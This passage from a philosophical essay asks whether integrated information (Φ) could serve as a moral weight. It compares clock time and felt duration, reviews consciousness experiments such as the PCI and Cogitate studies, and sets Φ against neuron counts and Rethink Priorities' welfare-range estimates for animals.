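Suppose a brain has a time step of 100 milliseconds and a chip has a time step of 1 microsecond. Both have a Φ of 1 and are in pain at −0.5. In one second, the brain goes through 10 moments and the chip goes through a million.

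If t is clock time, the brain and the chip each add −0.5 to the sum. If t is the number of moments, the brain adds 10 × −0.5 = −5 and the chip adds 1,000,000 × −0.5 = −500,000. Dividing both results by ten keeps a second of the brain's pain at −0.5 and changes the chip's contribution to −50,000.

Third, t could be felt duration, or how long the second feels to the subject. The answer then depends on what the chip's moments contain. One chip might be a copy of the brain that does everything 100,000 times as fast, so that a second feels like almost 28 hours. Another might update just as often but hear, think and remember at the brain's pace, so that each of its million moments is nearly the same as the one before.

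| What t measures | Brain | Chip with a sped-up mind | Chip with a mind at our pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Number of moments | −0.5 | −50,000 | −50,000 |
| Felt duration | −0.5 | −50,000 | −0.5 |

Clock time is the easiest of the three to measure, and it doesn't require knowing the grain. It also matches how people already count duration.

Counting moments seems to fit the argument from amount better. In IIT, each state of a complex comes with a whole experience, so a subject that has gone through more states seems to have had more experience in total. Someone who agrees with Bostrom that an exact duplicate of a brain in agony adds to the world's pain might say the same of each of the second chip's near-identical moments.

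But it is hard to believe that the second chip's pain is 100,000 times as bad as the brain's. The chip would complain no sooner than the brain, and it would remember the same second of pain afterwards. Using felt duration avoids this result, and if someone could say what felt duration is, most people would probably choose it for that reason.

### Time inside an experience

IIT has an account of felt time. In *Why does time feel the way it does?*, Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) start from the experience of hearing the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. When the fourth note sounds, the first three are still present in some way, as notes that have just gone by. Comolatti and colleagues conclude that a single experience contains a short stretch of time, running from "now" back to "then".

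Grasso and colleagues trace this to a row of units whose connections are stronger in one direction than the other. Sounds reach the row through a delay line, so each unit carries a trace of a slightly earlier moment than the unit before it. With seven units and 30 milliseconds per unit, the current state of the row covers about 210 milliseconds. Groups of units along the row specify distinctions whose causes lie towards "now" and whose effects lie towards "then". These distinctions overlap and combine into longer ones, and without that, they argue, time would feel fragmented.

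The experience of the melody belongs to the row's state at one time step, so it doesn't take 210 milliseconds to unroll. Comolatti and colleagues write that "time is a structure, not a process". The felt duration of a note is the number of instants it includes, which corresponds to the number of smallest distinctions inside a larger distinction. They predict that a longer row would make the felt present longer.

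If the length of the felt present depends on the length of a row of units in the system, multiplying Φ by it would count the same thing twice, because a longer row has more distinctions and relations, which already raise Φ. A row of seven units has 28 unbroken stretches that could each be a felt period, and a row of 14 has 105.

The account also doesn't support counting moments. Comolatti and colleagues accept that each new state brings a new experience. But a large unit's state depends on the 30 milliseconds before the present instant, and this window slides forward with every tick of the underlying physics. They put such a tick at perhaps a trillionth of a second, so successive experiences are identical or nearly so.

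So a second of a person's life might contain 33 experiences if we count only windows that don't overlap, or a trillion if we count every tick. The physical ticks are the same for every system, so if we count ticks, the brain and the chip each have a trillion experiences a second, and the ratio between their totals is the same as the ratio of their clock times. If we count separate windows, the chip has 100,000 times as many experiences per second as the brain.

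We might instead count a new moment only when some unit changes its state. An hour of steady pain would then count as a single moment if no unit changed state during that hour.

Overlap between successive experiences is also a problem. If the felt present spans seven instants, a twinge lasting one instant appears in seven successive experiences, first as happening now and then as receding. Adding up the pain in each of them counts the twinge seven times. This wouldn't affect comparisons if every subject's present had the same number of instants, but for a subject with a present of 70 instants, the sum would count each twinge 70 times. Perhaps a pain that has receded hurts less, or no longer hurts at all. IIT can't be used to determine this, because it has no account of valence.

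Finally, the account covers only the felt present. Estimates of its length mostly run from about 300 milliseconds to three seconds, though William James thought it could reach twelve seconds. So the account doesn't explain what it is for an afternoon of toothache to feel long. Some experiences, including, by some reports, the meditators' state of pure presence, also have no felt time. If t were felt duration, an hour of deep peace in that state would add nothing to the sum.

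### Minds that run faster

Philosophers have debated the speed of minds without relying on IIT. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine an uploaded mind that runs a thousand times faster than the brain it came from. One second on the clock is about 17 minutes for the upload. A four-year prison sentence would feel like 4,000 years to the upload if measured in clock time, but would end after a day and a half if measured in the upload's own time.

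They propose, but do not argue for, a principle of subjective rate of time, which says that when the duration of an experience matters in its own right, its subjective duration is what counts. They also distinguish the subjective rate of time from mistakes about how much time has passed. A stimulant might make someone's thoughts race and make more time seem to have passed, but the brain's basic processes probably run at much the same speed as before.

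(Under IIT, the principle would matter mainly for fast minds on hardware with a high Φ.)

Andreas Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), argues against the principle. He first sets aside beliefs about time, because someone who had six minutes of pain but believes it lasted five is no better off for the mistake. If subjective duration matters, the experience itself must differ in some way, and he looks for a theory that explains how.

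According to one theory, time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to events around us. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. Mogensen finds the theory plausible, but he sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's other thoughts are moving faster. Those thoughts might make the pain worse by adding dread, for instance, but that would be a difference in intensity.

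On another theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer when it takes up more of them, which is close to counting moments. In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, his summary of the paper, Mogensen can think of only one good reason why the number of frames should matter. If each frame is a brief burst of pain followed by a gap, packing the bursts more tightly fills more of each minute with pain. But then the pain is worse because it takes up more clock time. In IIT as Comolatti and colleagues describe it, one experience follows another without gaps, so this reason would not apply.

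Many people who discussed the paper with Mogensen raised the case of a computer that simulates someone in pain. If we halve its clock speed, the simulated person can't tell the difference, so it seems that we haven't made anything worse. Mogensen replies that two pains can be indistinguishable and still not be equally bad. Suppose one constant pain lasts one second and another lasts two. We can pair each instant of the first with the instant twice as far into the second, leaving no instant in either unpaired. Every pair feels the same, so by this test the two pains are indistinguishable, yet the longer one is surely worse.

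This reply works only if experience is continuous. If the first pain consists of 10 moments and the second of 20, no such pairing exists. IIT divides time into steps, so halving a chip's speed makes each moment last twice as long without changing the number of moments. Mogensen could say that a moment that lasts twice as long contains twice as much pain, but that returns to the question about the lamp and the book.

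A commenter on his summary gives a reason to doubt it. Slowing a processor's clock lengthens the wait between updates without slowing the signals inside the processor, and the commenter thinks this wait matters no more than a period of unconsciousness. Suppose an engineer stops a suffering chip between two updates and restarts it a year later. Albantakis and colleagues think a system stuck in one state might remain conscious. If the chip did, and we measured its suffering by clock time, we would count the pause as a year of suffering even though the chip would notice nothing.

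Measuring welfare by clock time is implausible when a whole mind slows down, and counting moments is implausible when the time step shrinks but the mind keeps its pace. Felt duration handles both cases well. But nobody has met Mogensen's challenge to explain what felt duration is in a way that shows why it matters. Using felt duration would also give suffering more weight relative to pleasure, since people report that time drags when they are in pain and passes quickly when they feel good.

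### Flickering lights

Differences in speed among animals are much smaller, and there is some evidence about them. A blinking light looks steady above a certain rate, called the critical flicker-fusion frequency. This is about 60 flashes a second for humans, 146 for the pied flycatcher (a small songbird) and 15 for the leatherback turtle. If felt duration rose in proportion to this frequency, an hour of pain would feel like 2.4 human hours to the flycatcher and 15 human minutes to the turtle.

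Jason Schukraft reviewed this evidence for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In *The Subjective Experience of Time*, he argues that songbirds and honey bees probably suffer more per minute than slower animals in comparable pain. A companion report, *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?*, gives values for more than 70 species, ranging from about 7 to 200 flashes a second. Small animals with a fast metabolism tend to have the highest values, which makes evolutionary sense because seeing quickly is most useful to an animal that can also move quickly.

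The measurements come from training an animal to choose between a flickering and a steady light, as researchers have done with chickens, or from recording its retina's response to flashes. The retina often responds to each flash at rates too fast for the animal to seem to notice the flicker, so retinal recordings can overstate how fast a flicker the animal perceives.

Even a good measurement may reveal little about felt time. A person's threshold falls in dim light, but time doesn't slow down when someone turns off a lamp. The test also underrates animals that rely on other senses, such as bats. And fast vision may only trigger fast reflexes. Extra time to think would help a ground squirrel that spots a predator, because it has to decide whether to run or which alarm call to give. A tsetse fly sees about as fast, but much of its behaviour is probably hardwired. Mogensen adds that people often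 report time slowing down in frightening emergencies, but people in a frightening free fall couldn't see events any more finely in time than usual.

Schukraft gives about a 40 percent chance that flicker fusion roughly tracks felt time under ideal conditions, and warns against putting flicker-fusion values straight into cost-effectiveness estimates. He gives a 70 percent chance that felt time differs between species. Mogensen gives only a 10 to 30 percent chance that it differs in ways that matter morally. His estimate is lower because he doubts that such differences affect how bad a pain is, not because he thinks they are less likely to exist.

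If a minute felt 1.5 times as long to a hen as to a farmer, the hens' benefit in the farming example would rise from 200 to 300, and the reform would do more good than harm at any weight above 1/600 instead of 1/400. The difference would matter only if a hen's weight were near those values, which is unlikely if Φ grows steeply with size.

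## What experiments have and have not tested

Moral weights have to support ratios. If a farmer's moral weight is 400 times a hen's, the farmer should have 400 times as much of whatever the weight measures. Temperatures in Celsius don't support ratios. Water at 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as water at 10 degrees, because zero on that scale is just the point where water freezes. Φ has a natural zero, since a system without any distinctions has no Φ and, according to IIT, no experience. But to use Φ as a moral weight, we would also need evidence that a system with twice the Φ has twice as much experience.

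Nobody can compute Φ for a brain, so no experiment has tested Φ as a moral weight. Researchers have tested a simpler index inspired by integrated information theory, and some of the theory's predictions about where and when brain activity accompanies experience.

### The response to a magnetic pulse

The simpler index is the perturbational complexity index (PCI). It is based on the idea that when something disturbs a conscious brain, many areas should respond, and in different ways.

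Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, measured the perturbational complexity index (PCI) in 24 patients with severe brain injuries. They held a coil against the patient's head, sent a brief magnetic pulse into the cortex about every two seconds, and recorded the brain's electrical activity with 60 electrodes on the scalp. They used many repetitions to work out which parts of the cortex reliably responded in the first 300 milliseconds, and when. They entered the results in a table of ones and zeros, with place along one side and time along the other. Then they measured how far a computer could compress the table and adjusted for the proportion of ones. The PCI runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the table is harder to compress.

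A response can score low in two ways. Under the anaesthetic propofol, only the area near the coil responds, so the table is mostly zeros. Under xenon, a slow wave spreads widely but looks much the same everywhere, so the table is repetitive. According to the review *Dreaming during anaesthesia* (2026), none of the six volunteers given propofol or the six given xenon reported a dream afterwards, but all six given ketamine did. The ketamine group's PCI was about as high as when they were awake. This is good evidence that the index tracks experience, not just whether someone can respond.

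Researchers had earlier set a cut-off of 0.31, using healthy volunteers and brain-injured patients who could communicate. It perfectly separated wakefulness, dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia from dreamless sleep and other anaesthesia. In a later group of 81 patients with disorders of consciousness, it detected 94.7 percent of those in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but reliable signs of purposeful behaviour. Sinitsyn and colleagues detected 11 of 12 such patients, or 92 percent.

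Scores were also above the cut-off in 4 of 11 patients who showed only reflexes. Six months later, one of the four had become minimally conscious, two had not improved, and there was no information on the fourth. These patients may have been conscious all along, or the high scores may have been false alarms.

*Consciousness and complexity* (Sarasso, Casali and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 182 studies that used the perturbational complexity index (PCI) or related measures. Every study that compared conscious and unconscious states found more complexity in the conscious state. The PCI has unusually strong support as a test of consciousness in humans.

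### Why a cut-off gives no ratio

A good test of whether someone is conscious need not measure how conscious they are. If we cubed every PCI score and moved the cut-off from 0.31 to about 0.03, the test would classify every patient the same way. But someone who scored 0.6 would now have eight times the score of someone who scored 0.3, instead of twice. We can't tell from the detection rates which of these ratios, if either, matches the ratio between their levels of consciousness.

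Among conscious people, the PCI may not measure the amount of experience. *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses* describes an experiment in which volunteers took a dose of ketamine too low to anaesthetise them but high enough to cause a psychedelic state. Their spontaneous brain activity became more complex, but their PCI didn't change. This suggests that the PCI instead measures whether a brain can sustain experience.

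The PCI is also a proxy for Φ rather than an estimate of it. Barrett and colleagues, who classify it this way, distinguish approximations, whose error has a known limit, from proxies, which only tend to correlate with the quantity of interest. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's, and physicists can calculate how much their predictions will differ for a given rocket. A country's economic output is only a proxy for its standard of living. Barrett and colleagues say that measures like the PCI reflect at most two of the six properties from which IIT starts. When researchers tested several proxies for Φ on simple simulated systems, the same change often raised some and lowered others.

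Since the PCI can't exceed 1 and Φ may be hyper-astronomically large, scores of 0.3 and 0.6 could belong to brains whose Φ differs by a factor of two or of 10^100. The results also fit global workspace theory, IIT's best-known rival, so they don't show that consciousness depends on integrated information. Barrett and colleagues doubt, however, that anyone would have developed the index without IIT.

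Comparing species adds further problems. *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* (Claar, Rembado and colleagues, 2023) used a version of the index with no upper limit. Mice scored 45.5 on average when awake and 16.5 under anaesthesia. A mouse's score depends heavily on the test, so a moral weight calculated by dividing a human's score by a mouse's would too. Stimulating deep layers of the cortex gave an average of 52.7, compared with 35.6 for shallow layers. Averaging over more pulses can also raise the score.

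The mice scored 55.2 when sitting quietly and 39.9 when running. If these scores were used as moral weights, a mouse's welfare would count about 28% less while it was running than while it was sitting quietly.

Using the same equipment on both species wouldn't tell us how conscious an awake mouse is compared with an awake human. Researchers could set the human cut-off because people can say whether they had an experience, and mice can't. The drop under anaesthesia is still some evidence that an anaesthetised mouse is less conscious than an awake one.

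### The Cogitate study

The largest test of IIT so far compared it with global workspace theory, which holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. In that theory, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. IIT's proponents expect the main complex to lie towards the back.

The Cogitate Consortium published the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each, while watching for occasional targets. The researchers scanned 120 participants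 with functional MRI and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. In the remaining 34, who were epilepsy patients, they recorded brain activity from electrodes already implanted inside the skull.

| Question | IIT's prediction | Result | Workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the information about what someone sees? | At the back, and adding the front doesn't help | Held | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Held for faces versus objects, mostly failed for which way a face was turned |
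| What happens while someone keeps looking? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | Held for the kind of image, failed for which way a face was turned | The prefrontal cortex responds when the image appears and again when it disappears | No clear second response |
| Which areas synchronise? | Early and later visual areas, for as long as the image lasts | Failed, because any synchrony was brief | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | Failed on the agreed measure, found with another |

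The lack of lasting synchrony was the most direct challenge to IIT. Neither the electrodes inside patients' skulls nor the magnetic recordings showed it. The electrodes may have missed it, since only 12 were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, but the magnetic recordings didn't have this gap. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could also revise which brain areas matter and keep the mathematics.

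None of the predictions concerned the size of Φ, and the study didn't even use a proxy for integrated information. A version of IIT in which Φ grows with the square root of a system's size could have made the same predictions as one in which it grows hyper-astronomically. So even if every prediction had held, we would know no more about how the farmer's moral weight compares with the hen's.

The INTREPID consortium is also testing whether people's experience changes when silent neurons lose the ability to fire. A positive result would support one of IIT's strangest claims and make it harder to dismiss the idea that idle circuits can affect a being's moral weight. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe planned experiments on mice and non-human primates.

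### The charge of pseudoscience

In September 2023, after the first Cogitate results became public, more than 100 academics called IIT pseudoscience in an open letter, quoted in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*. They argued that the label should apply until "the theory as a whole" was testable, and that testing hand-picked parts shared by many other theories wasn't enough.

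The critics developed their argument in *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng, 2025), published in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. They maintain that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact" (The New York Times, 2025). In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assessed the charge and tried to draw constructive lessons from the dispute.

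Requiring a test of the whole theory seems too strict. Physicists accept general relativity although nobody can report back from inside a black hole. But they have checked its equations in many other places, whereas nobody has checked IIT's formula for Φ against any brain. A theory can be scientific even if its central formula is untested, but moral weights based on Φ depend on that formula. The critics' complaint therefore applies here whether or not their label for IIT is right.

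Nor would the theory's popularity settle the matter. Nautilus mentions a survey at the field's main conference in which nearly half of respondents called IIT definitely or probably promising. More recently, two prominent neuroscientists, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, argued in the journal *Neuron* that grand theories of consciousness haven't earned their keep, according to Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*

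### What Barrett and colleagues keep

The 2026 assessment by Barrett and colleagues is more sympathetic to IIT than the open letter, but almost as discouraging for anyone who wants to use Φ as a weight. They value IIT's method of starting from experience, and they count its accounts of felt space and time as achievements that no other major theory has matched. They also don't consider it a serious objection that IIT implies traces of consciousness almost everywhere, since every theory of consciousness has some implausible implication.

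However, they reject the idea that a higher Φ simply means more consciousness. They suggest replacing Φ with several quantities, such as its average over time, how much the contents of experience vary, and how complex the cause-effect structure is. An inactive grid of logic gates would then have a high average Φ but only a minimal kind of consciousness, because its experience would be simple and unchanging.

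Using several quantities, such as average Φ and complexity, makes the theory more plausible but doesn't give us a single moral weight. If one being has ten times the average Φ of another but a tenth of the complexity, which one counts for more depends on how we combine the two numbers, and the theory has no rule for combining them. Barrett and colleagues also doubt that any such set of quantities would capture the capacity for suffering.

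They think the formulas themselves need rewriting, because IIT describes separate units that change in steps, while the best theories in physics describe continuous fields. Someone would then have to prove that the new formulas were the only ones that fitted the axioms. Otherwise, two versions could fit equally well and give a hen very different moral weights.

Some of the same researchers have proposed a "weak" IIT that can be pursued now. They look for measures of information that correlate with aspects of consciousness in particular experiments, without claiming that an experience is identical to a causal structure. The PCI results support this version as strongly as they support the full theory. But, as with the symmetry theory of valence, a correlation found in humans might not hold for hens or computer chips.

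### What could supply a ratio

In principle, an experiment could test whether ratios of Φ matter within one person. Suppose researchers could compute Φ and had a drug that halved it without changing how intense a pain felt. Volunteers could experience painful heat on the arm with and without the drug, then choose which to repeat. If they judged one minute without the drug to be as bad as two minutes with it, and as bad as ten minutes with a drug that cut Φ to a tenth, that would be evidence for weighting pain by Φ. If they judged equal durations to be equally bad, that would be evidence against it. The drugs would have to leave memory intact, because the volunteers would be comparing remembered pains.

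No volunteer can compare being a person with being a hen from experience. A hen's choices can show which of two pens it prefers, and might reveal how bad one of its states is relative to another, but they can't reveal how bad either state is on a human scale.

The only way to connect the two scales may be to extrapolate. Physicists do this when they estimate the temperature at the centre of the Sun, which nobody has measured directly, using laws they have tested under many other conditions. If Φ correctly predicted people's choices across sleepiness, brain injury and many different drugs, we would have some reason to trust it for monkeys. We would have less reason to trust it for hens, whose brains differ more from ours, and less still for computer chips.

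## Φ compared with neuron counts and other proxies

People who decide how to spend money on animals have to do so before anyone has calculated a hen's Φ, so they use proxies that are easier to measure, mainly neuron counts and lists of what an animal can do and feel. If these proxies are bad enough, Φ might be worth using even though it is untested.

### Counting neurons

If welfare counts in proportion to neurons, a human's welfare counts about 390 times as much as a chicken's. The hens in the farming example then gain 200 / 390, or about 0.51, which barely outweighs the farmer's loss of 0.5.

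The philosopher William MacAskill suggests using neuron counts as a rough rule. He reasons that conscious pain results from the activity of neurons, so it shouldn't matter whether the neurons belong to one human or to 400 chickens. Few others have given a reason. Adam Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, a review for Rethink Priorities, notes that supporters treat the count as a stand-in, much as economists use consumption to estimate how well off people are.

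Brain mass is even easier to measure, but it is a poor guide to the number of neurons. Birds tend to have small neurons because they have to stay light enough to fly, while whales can have large ones because water supports their weight. A honey bee's brain weighs about a milligram and a human's about 1.5 kilograms, so a bee would count for about 1/1,500,000 of a human by mass, but about 1/90,000 by neuron count. Dividing brain mass by body mass doesn't help much, since shrews would then rank highest.

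Some people count only cortical neurons, to leave out those that mainly run a large body. Humans have about 16 billion of these and pigs roughly 400 million. Fish and insects have no cortex, so people using this measure must choose another part of their brains to count. Scott Alexander, quoted by Shriver, estimates that cows have six times as many cortical neurons as chickens, and uses this to ask which meat does less harm. A cow provides 135 times as many calories as a chicken. If killing an animal is bad in proportion to its moral weight, beef is the better choice unless a cow counts for more than 135 chickens. If moral weight equals Φ, a cow whose main complex is slightly larger than a chicken's could easily count for more than that.

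Almost no neuron data exist for farmed fish. Researchers have published counts for guppies, zebrafish and cleaner fish, all of which weigh less than four grams, while a farmed salmon weighs about three kilograms. Some researchers have assumed that salmon have 10 million neurons, the same as zebrafish. A curve fitted to 131 species, mostly not fish, predicts 1.9 billion, and correcting it for the small brains of fish lowers this to about 130 million. Under these three estimates, a salmon's moral weight could be 1/8,600, 1/45 or 1/660 of a human's, respectively.

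### Shriver's case against the count

One argument for neuron counts is that they correlate with intelligence, and that more intelligent animals matter more. Shriver doubts both steps. How much a brain can compute also depends on how many connections its neurons have, how far apart they are, how fast signals travel and how often each neuron can fire. Some of these factors favour small brains. In a summary of the review, Rethink Priorities points out that bees can recognise an object with one sense after learning it with another, and that they also play. As for the second step, hardly anyone thinks a child's pain matters less because the child would do worse on an intelligence test.

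A second argument, the closest to the argument for Φ, is that more neurons produce more consciousness, or stronger pleasure and pain. Shriver finds mixed evidence for this in human brains. In one experiment, painful stimulation over eight days increased the volume of several brain regions. But chronic pain is usually associated with less tissue in the regions that process pain. In 2013, researchers trained a program to detect acute pain from brain scans with over 90 percent accuracy, and it had to use decreases in activity in some places as well as increases in others.

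These findings count against a simple link between neurons and pain, but they are weak evidence about hens because human brains are all roughly the same size. A 390-fold difference in neurons could matter even if a difference of a few percent doesn't.

Shriver also imagines replacing one connection in a small circuit with a chain of five neurons, each of which fires whenever the one before it does. The circuit then has 62.5 percent more neurons but still turns the same inputs into the same outputs, so it would be strange if its pain counted for 62.5 percent more. Supporters of neuron counts can answer that evolution tends to remove useless neurons, so extra neurons in an animal usually do something. That answer is good enough for a rule of thumb about animals, but not for Φ, which is supposed to hold for any hardware, including chips with idle parts added by an engineer.

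Like Φ, neuron counts also don't show whether an animal is doing well or badly, because the same neuron could pass on signals in a circuit for pain, pleasure or something neutral. This refutes the idea that each neuron carries its own bit of suffering, but animals with more neurons could still have a wider welfare range.

More neurons might widen the range by letting an animal distinguish more degrees of pleasure and pain. Shriver describes two possibilities from the philosopher Henry Shevlin. The extra degrees could lie between the old extremes, like millimetre marks added to a centimetre ruler, or beyond them, as if the ruler were extended at both ends. Only the second would make the worst pain worse. We have no evidence that settles which is right, and a supporter of Φ faces the same question about whether a richer experience has wider extremes or only finer degrees.

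The third argument is that the abilities that matter for welfare require a minimum capacity to process information. To feel pain in a foot, for example, an animal probably needs some representation of its body, some way to register intensity and some link to behaviour. Shriver accepts this but thinks we should test for the abilities themselves. Since bees do so much with about a million neurons, neuron count is a poor guide to which abilities an animal has.

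Neuron counts rank humans above chimpanzees, chimpanzees above dogs, and dogs above chickens and fruit flies, as most people would. This match gives us little reason to use them as moral weights, because ranking animals by cuteness, which nobody should do, would also match many of our intuitions.

Shriver concludes that neuron counts should be one part of a combined score. They also seem better than the current practice in economics, which gives animals no weight at all, though almost any positive weight would be an improvement on that.

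### Tomasik's case for size, and against it

In an essay on brain size at Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik sets out arguments for and against giving larger brains more weight, and remains undecided. One argument in favor, from Robert Wiblin, is that if an imaginary Mouse+ had a brain that could do everything an ordinary mouse's can and much more, the extra abilities should count for something. They might, but if Mouse+ only has a better sense of smell, it is not obvious that its pain is any worse.

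Tomasik also notes that small regions involved in pleasure take up about a cubic centimetre in humans and a cubic millimetre in rodents, a thousandfold difference that roughly matches the difference in total neurons. This partly answers the worry that most neurons have nothing to do with feeling, at least for comparisons between humans and rodents.

On the other side, Tomasik describes Harry, who is exercising to music when his knee starts to hurt. He hardly notices when only 50 of his neurons are signalling pain and 500 are signalling pleasure. Sam the snail gets a shock that also produces 50 pain signals, but he has only 5 pleasure signals, and he recoils at once. If what matters is a signal's strength relative to everything else in the brain, a small animal's pain could be as bad as ours.

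This view has absurd results when taken to its limit. A branch predictor is a circuit in a computer processor that guesses which instructions will come next. It can only succeed or fail, so every wrong guess is the worst thing that can happen to it. If we gave it the same weight as a person, the wrong guesses made during ordinary computing would amount to a moral catastrophe.

As a compromise, Tomasik suggests raising the number of neurons to a power between 0 and 1. A human has about 100,000 times as many neurons as a cockroach, but Tomasik's intuition is that a human matters at most 100 times as much, which gives a power of 2/5. A hen would then count for about 1/11 of a human instead of 1/390. The idea that moral weight grows more slowly than neuron count has some support, since honey bee workers show 59 distinct behaviours by one count, and moose only 22. But the power of 2/5 comes from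 an intuition about cockroaches. Someone who thinks consciousness grows faster than brain size would choose a power above 1, and in the farming example a power of 1.004 is enough to make the reform do net harm.

### Scoring animals by their traits

Rethink Priorities has tried to estimate welfare ranges more directly. Its researchers started from theories of what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping animals learn or giving them a common scale for choosing between food and safety. They then looked for traits that should vary with these functions, and *The Welfare Range Table* records the evidence on more than 90 traits in 11 farmed species. Many entries are unknown, and emotional traits are among the least studied.

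Duffy explains in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* how the team turned the table into numbers. Reviewers judged how likely a species was to have each trait. For instance, "likely yes" meant a probability between 75 and 100 percent, while "unknown" counted as zero. A program then used these probabilities to randomly assign traits to the species 10,000 times. Traits the team was confident about counted five times as much as the others.

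Suppose the list had 10 confident traits, worth 5 points each, and 20 others, worth 1 point each. The method assumes that humans have them all, so a human would score 10 × 5 + 20 = 70. A hen with 6 of the confident traits and 10 of the others would score 40, so its welfare range would be 40/70, or 0.57 of a human's. Other models apply different formulas to the scores. Cubing them, for example, would reduce the hen's range to 0.19 without any new evidence about hens.

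The team adjusted the results for a 28 percent chance that flicker-fusion frequency matters and multiplied them by the probability that the animal is sentient. It gave eight trait models and one neuron count model equal weight. The table compares the resulting estimates with a weight based on neuron count alone.

| Animal | Neurons | Weight by neuron count | Median welfare range, 2023 (5th to 95th percentile) |
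|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Pig | about 2.2 billion | 1/39 | 0.515 (0.005 to 1.031) |
| Chicken | 220 million | 1/390 | 0.332 (0.002 to 0.869) |
| Carp | unknown (10 million if like a zebrafish) | 1/8,600 | 0.089 (0 to 0.568) |
| Salmon | unknown (10 million if like a zebrafish) | 1/8,600 | 0.056 (0 to 0.513) |
| Honey bee | 950,000 | 1/90,000 | 0.071 (0 to 0.461) |
| Black soldier fly | about 11,000 (larva) | 1/7,700,000 | 0.013 (0 to 0.196) |

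At the median estimate for chickens, the hens' benefit in the farming example is worth about 66, more than 130 times the farmer's loss. At the 5th percentile, the benefit is worth 0.4, so the reform does net harm.

The low figures for pigs and chickens come from the neuron count model. Without it, the pig's 5th percentile rises from 0.005 to 0.20. The figure of 0.005 seems to reflect the neurons in a pig's cortex, not its whole brain. The pig's upper figure, above 1, comes from a model in which less intelligent animals suffer more because they can't reason their fears away.

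The project's later book, Bob Fischer's *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), calls its results "tentative, proof-of-concept". Its mean estimates are 0.44 for pigs, 0.40 for chickens, 0.24 for carp and 0.073 for black soldier flies. The shrimp estimate rose from an earlier median of 0.031 to a mean of 0.27, almost nine times as high. Fischer, a philosopher who led the project, says the project now stands behind only the book's figures.

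Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, objects that the project treats traits as present or absent when many come in degrees. Shrimp and bonobos are both social, for example, but bonobos probably have far more complex social lives. He adds that a list of 5,000 narrow traits might widen the gap between humans and simpler animals. In reply, Fischer agreed with these limitations, called the models "toy models" and said nobody should trust them on their own. He also pointed out that some errors work against animals, since correcting for missing research would raise the figures for fish and flies.

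Fischer's main defence is that we should assume small differences between species until someone justifies larger ones. Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the Intensity of Valenced Experience across Species* similarly argues that we have more reason to think other mammals' feelings are about as intense as ours than to think ours are far more intense. This is a reasonable starting point for pigs, whose nervous systems resemble ours. It is harder to defend for flies, and someone who started from a different assumption could derive much smaller weights from the same table of traits.

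The trait-based estimates are correlated with neuron counts. Vasco Grilo, in *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, found that raising an animal's neuron count, as a fraction of a human's, to the power 0.188 explains 78.6 percent of the variation in the book's estimates. For a hen, this gives about a third of a human's welfare range. So the two methods rank species in largely the same order but differ in how fast welfare ranges shrink as brains get smaller.

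### Where Φ would change the ranking

The cerebellum holds four fifths of our neurons, so a person without one would have a fifth of the usual moral weight by neuron count. Their weight by Φ would stay about the same. Scoring them on a list of traits would also give nearly the usual result, because they can still learn, make choices and feel pain.

Φ clearly does better than a total neuron count here, but we don't need IIT to get this result. Counting only cortical neurons would also work, and a paper on global workspace theory that Tomasik quotes excludes the cerebellum too, for lacking the connections needed to broadcast information.

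Elephants have about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as humans, and their brains are two to three times as heavy as ours. Weighting by either measure would make an elephant's welfare count for more than a person's. But about 251 billion of those neurons are in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex has about 5.6 billion, roughly a third of the human number, so weighting by cortical neurons would make a person's welfare count for more.

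Φ would probably rank humans first too, but by an absurd margin. If every cortical neuron were a unit and Φ grew at the rate Mayeux estimates for the ring, the human's Φ would have about eight times as many digits as the elephant's. If the human cortex instead split into three equal complexes while the elephant's stayed whole, the elephant's Φ would be larger by an equally absurd margin. Rethink Priorities didn't score elephants. Its basic trait score couldn't rank them above humans anyway, because Rethink Priorities assumes that humans have every listed trait.

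Large parrots and crows have at least as many forebrain neurons as some monkeys with much larger brains. The monkey would therefore rank higher by brain mass, but equal or lower by forebrain neuron count. Φ would depend on how the neurons are wired. A bird's forebrain isn't arranged in layers like a mammal's cortex, and nobody has calculated whether its circuits form one large complex or many small ones. A trait list compares what the animals can do, regardless of how tightly their neurons are packed. A crow that solves problems as well as a monkey would get credit for that ability, but only if someone had tested it.

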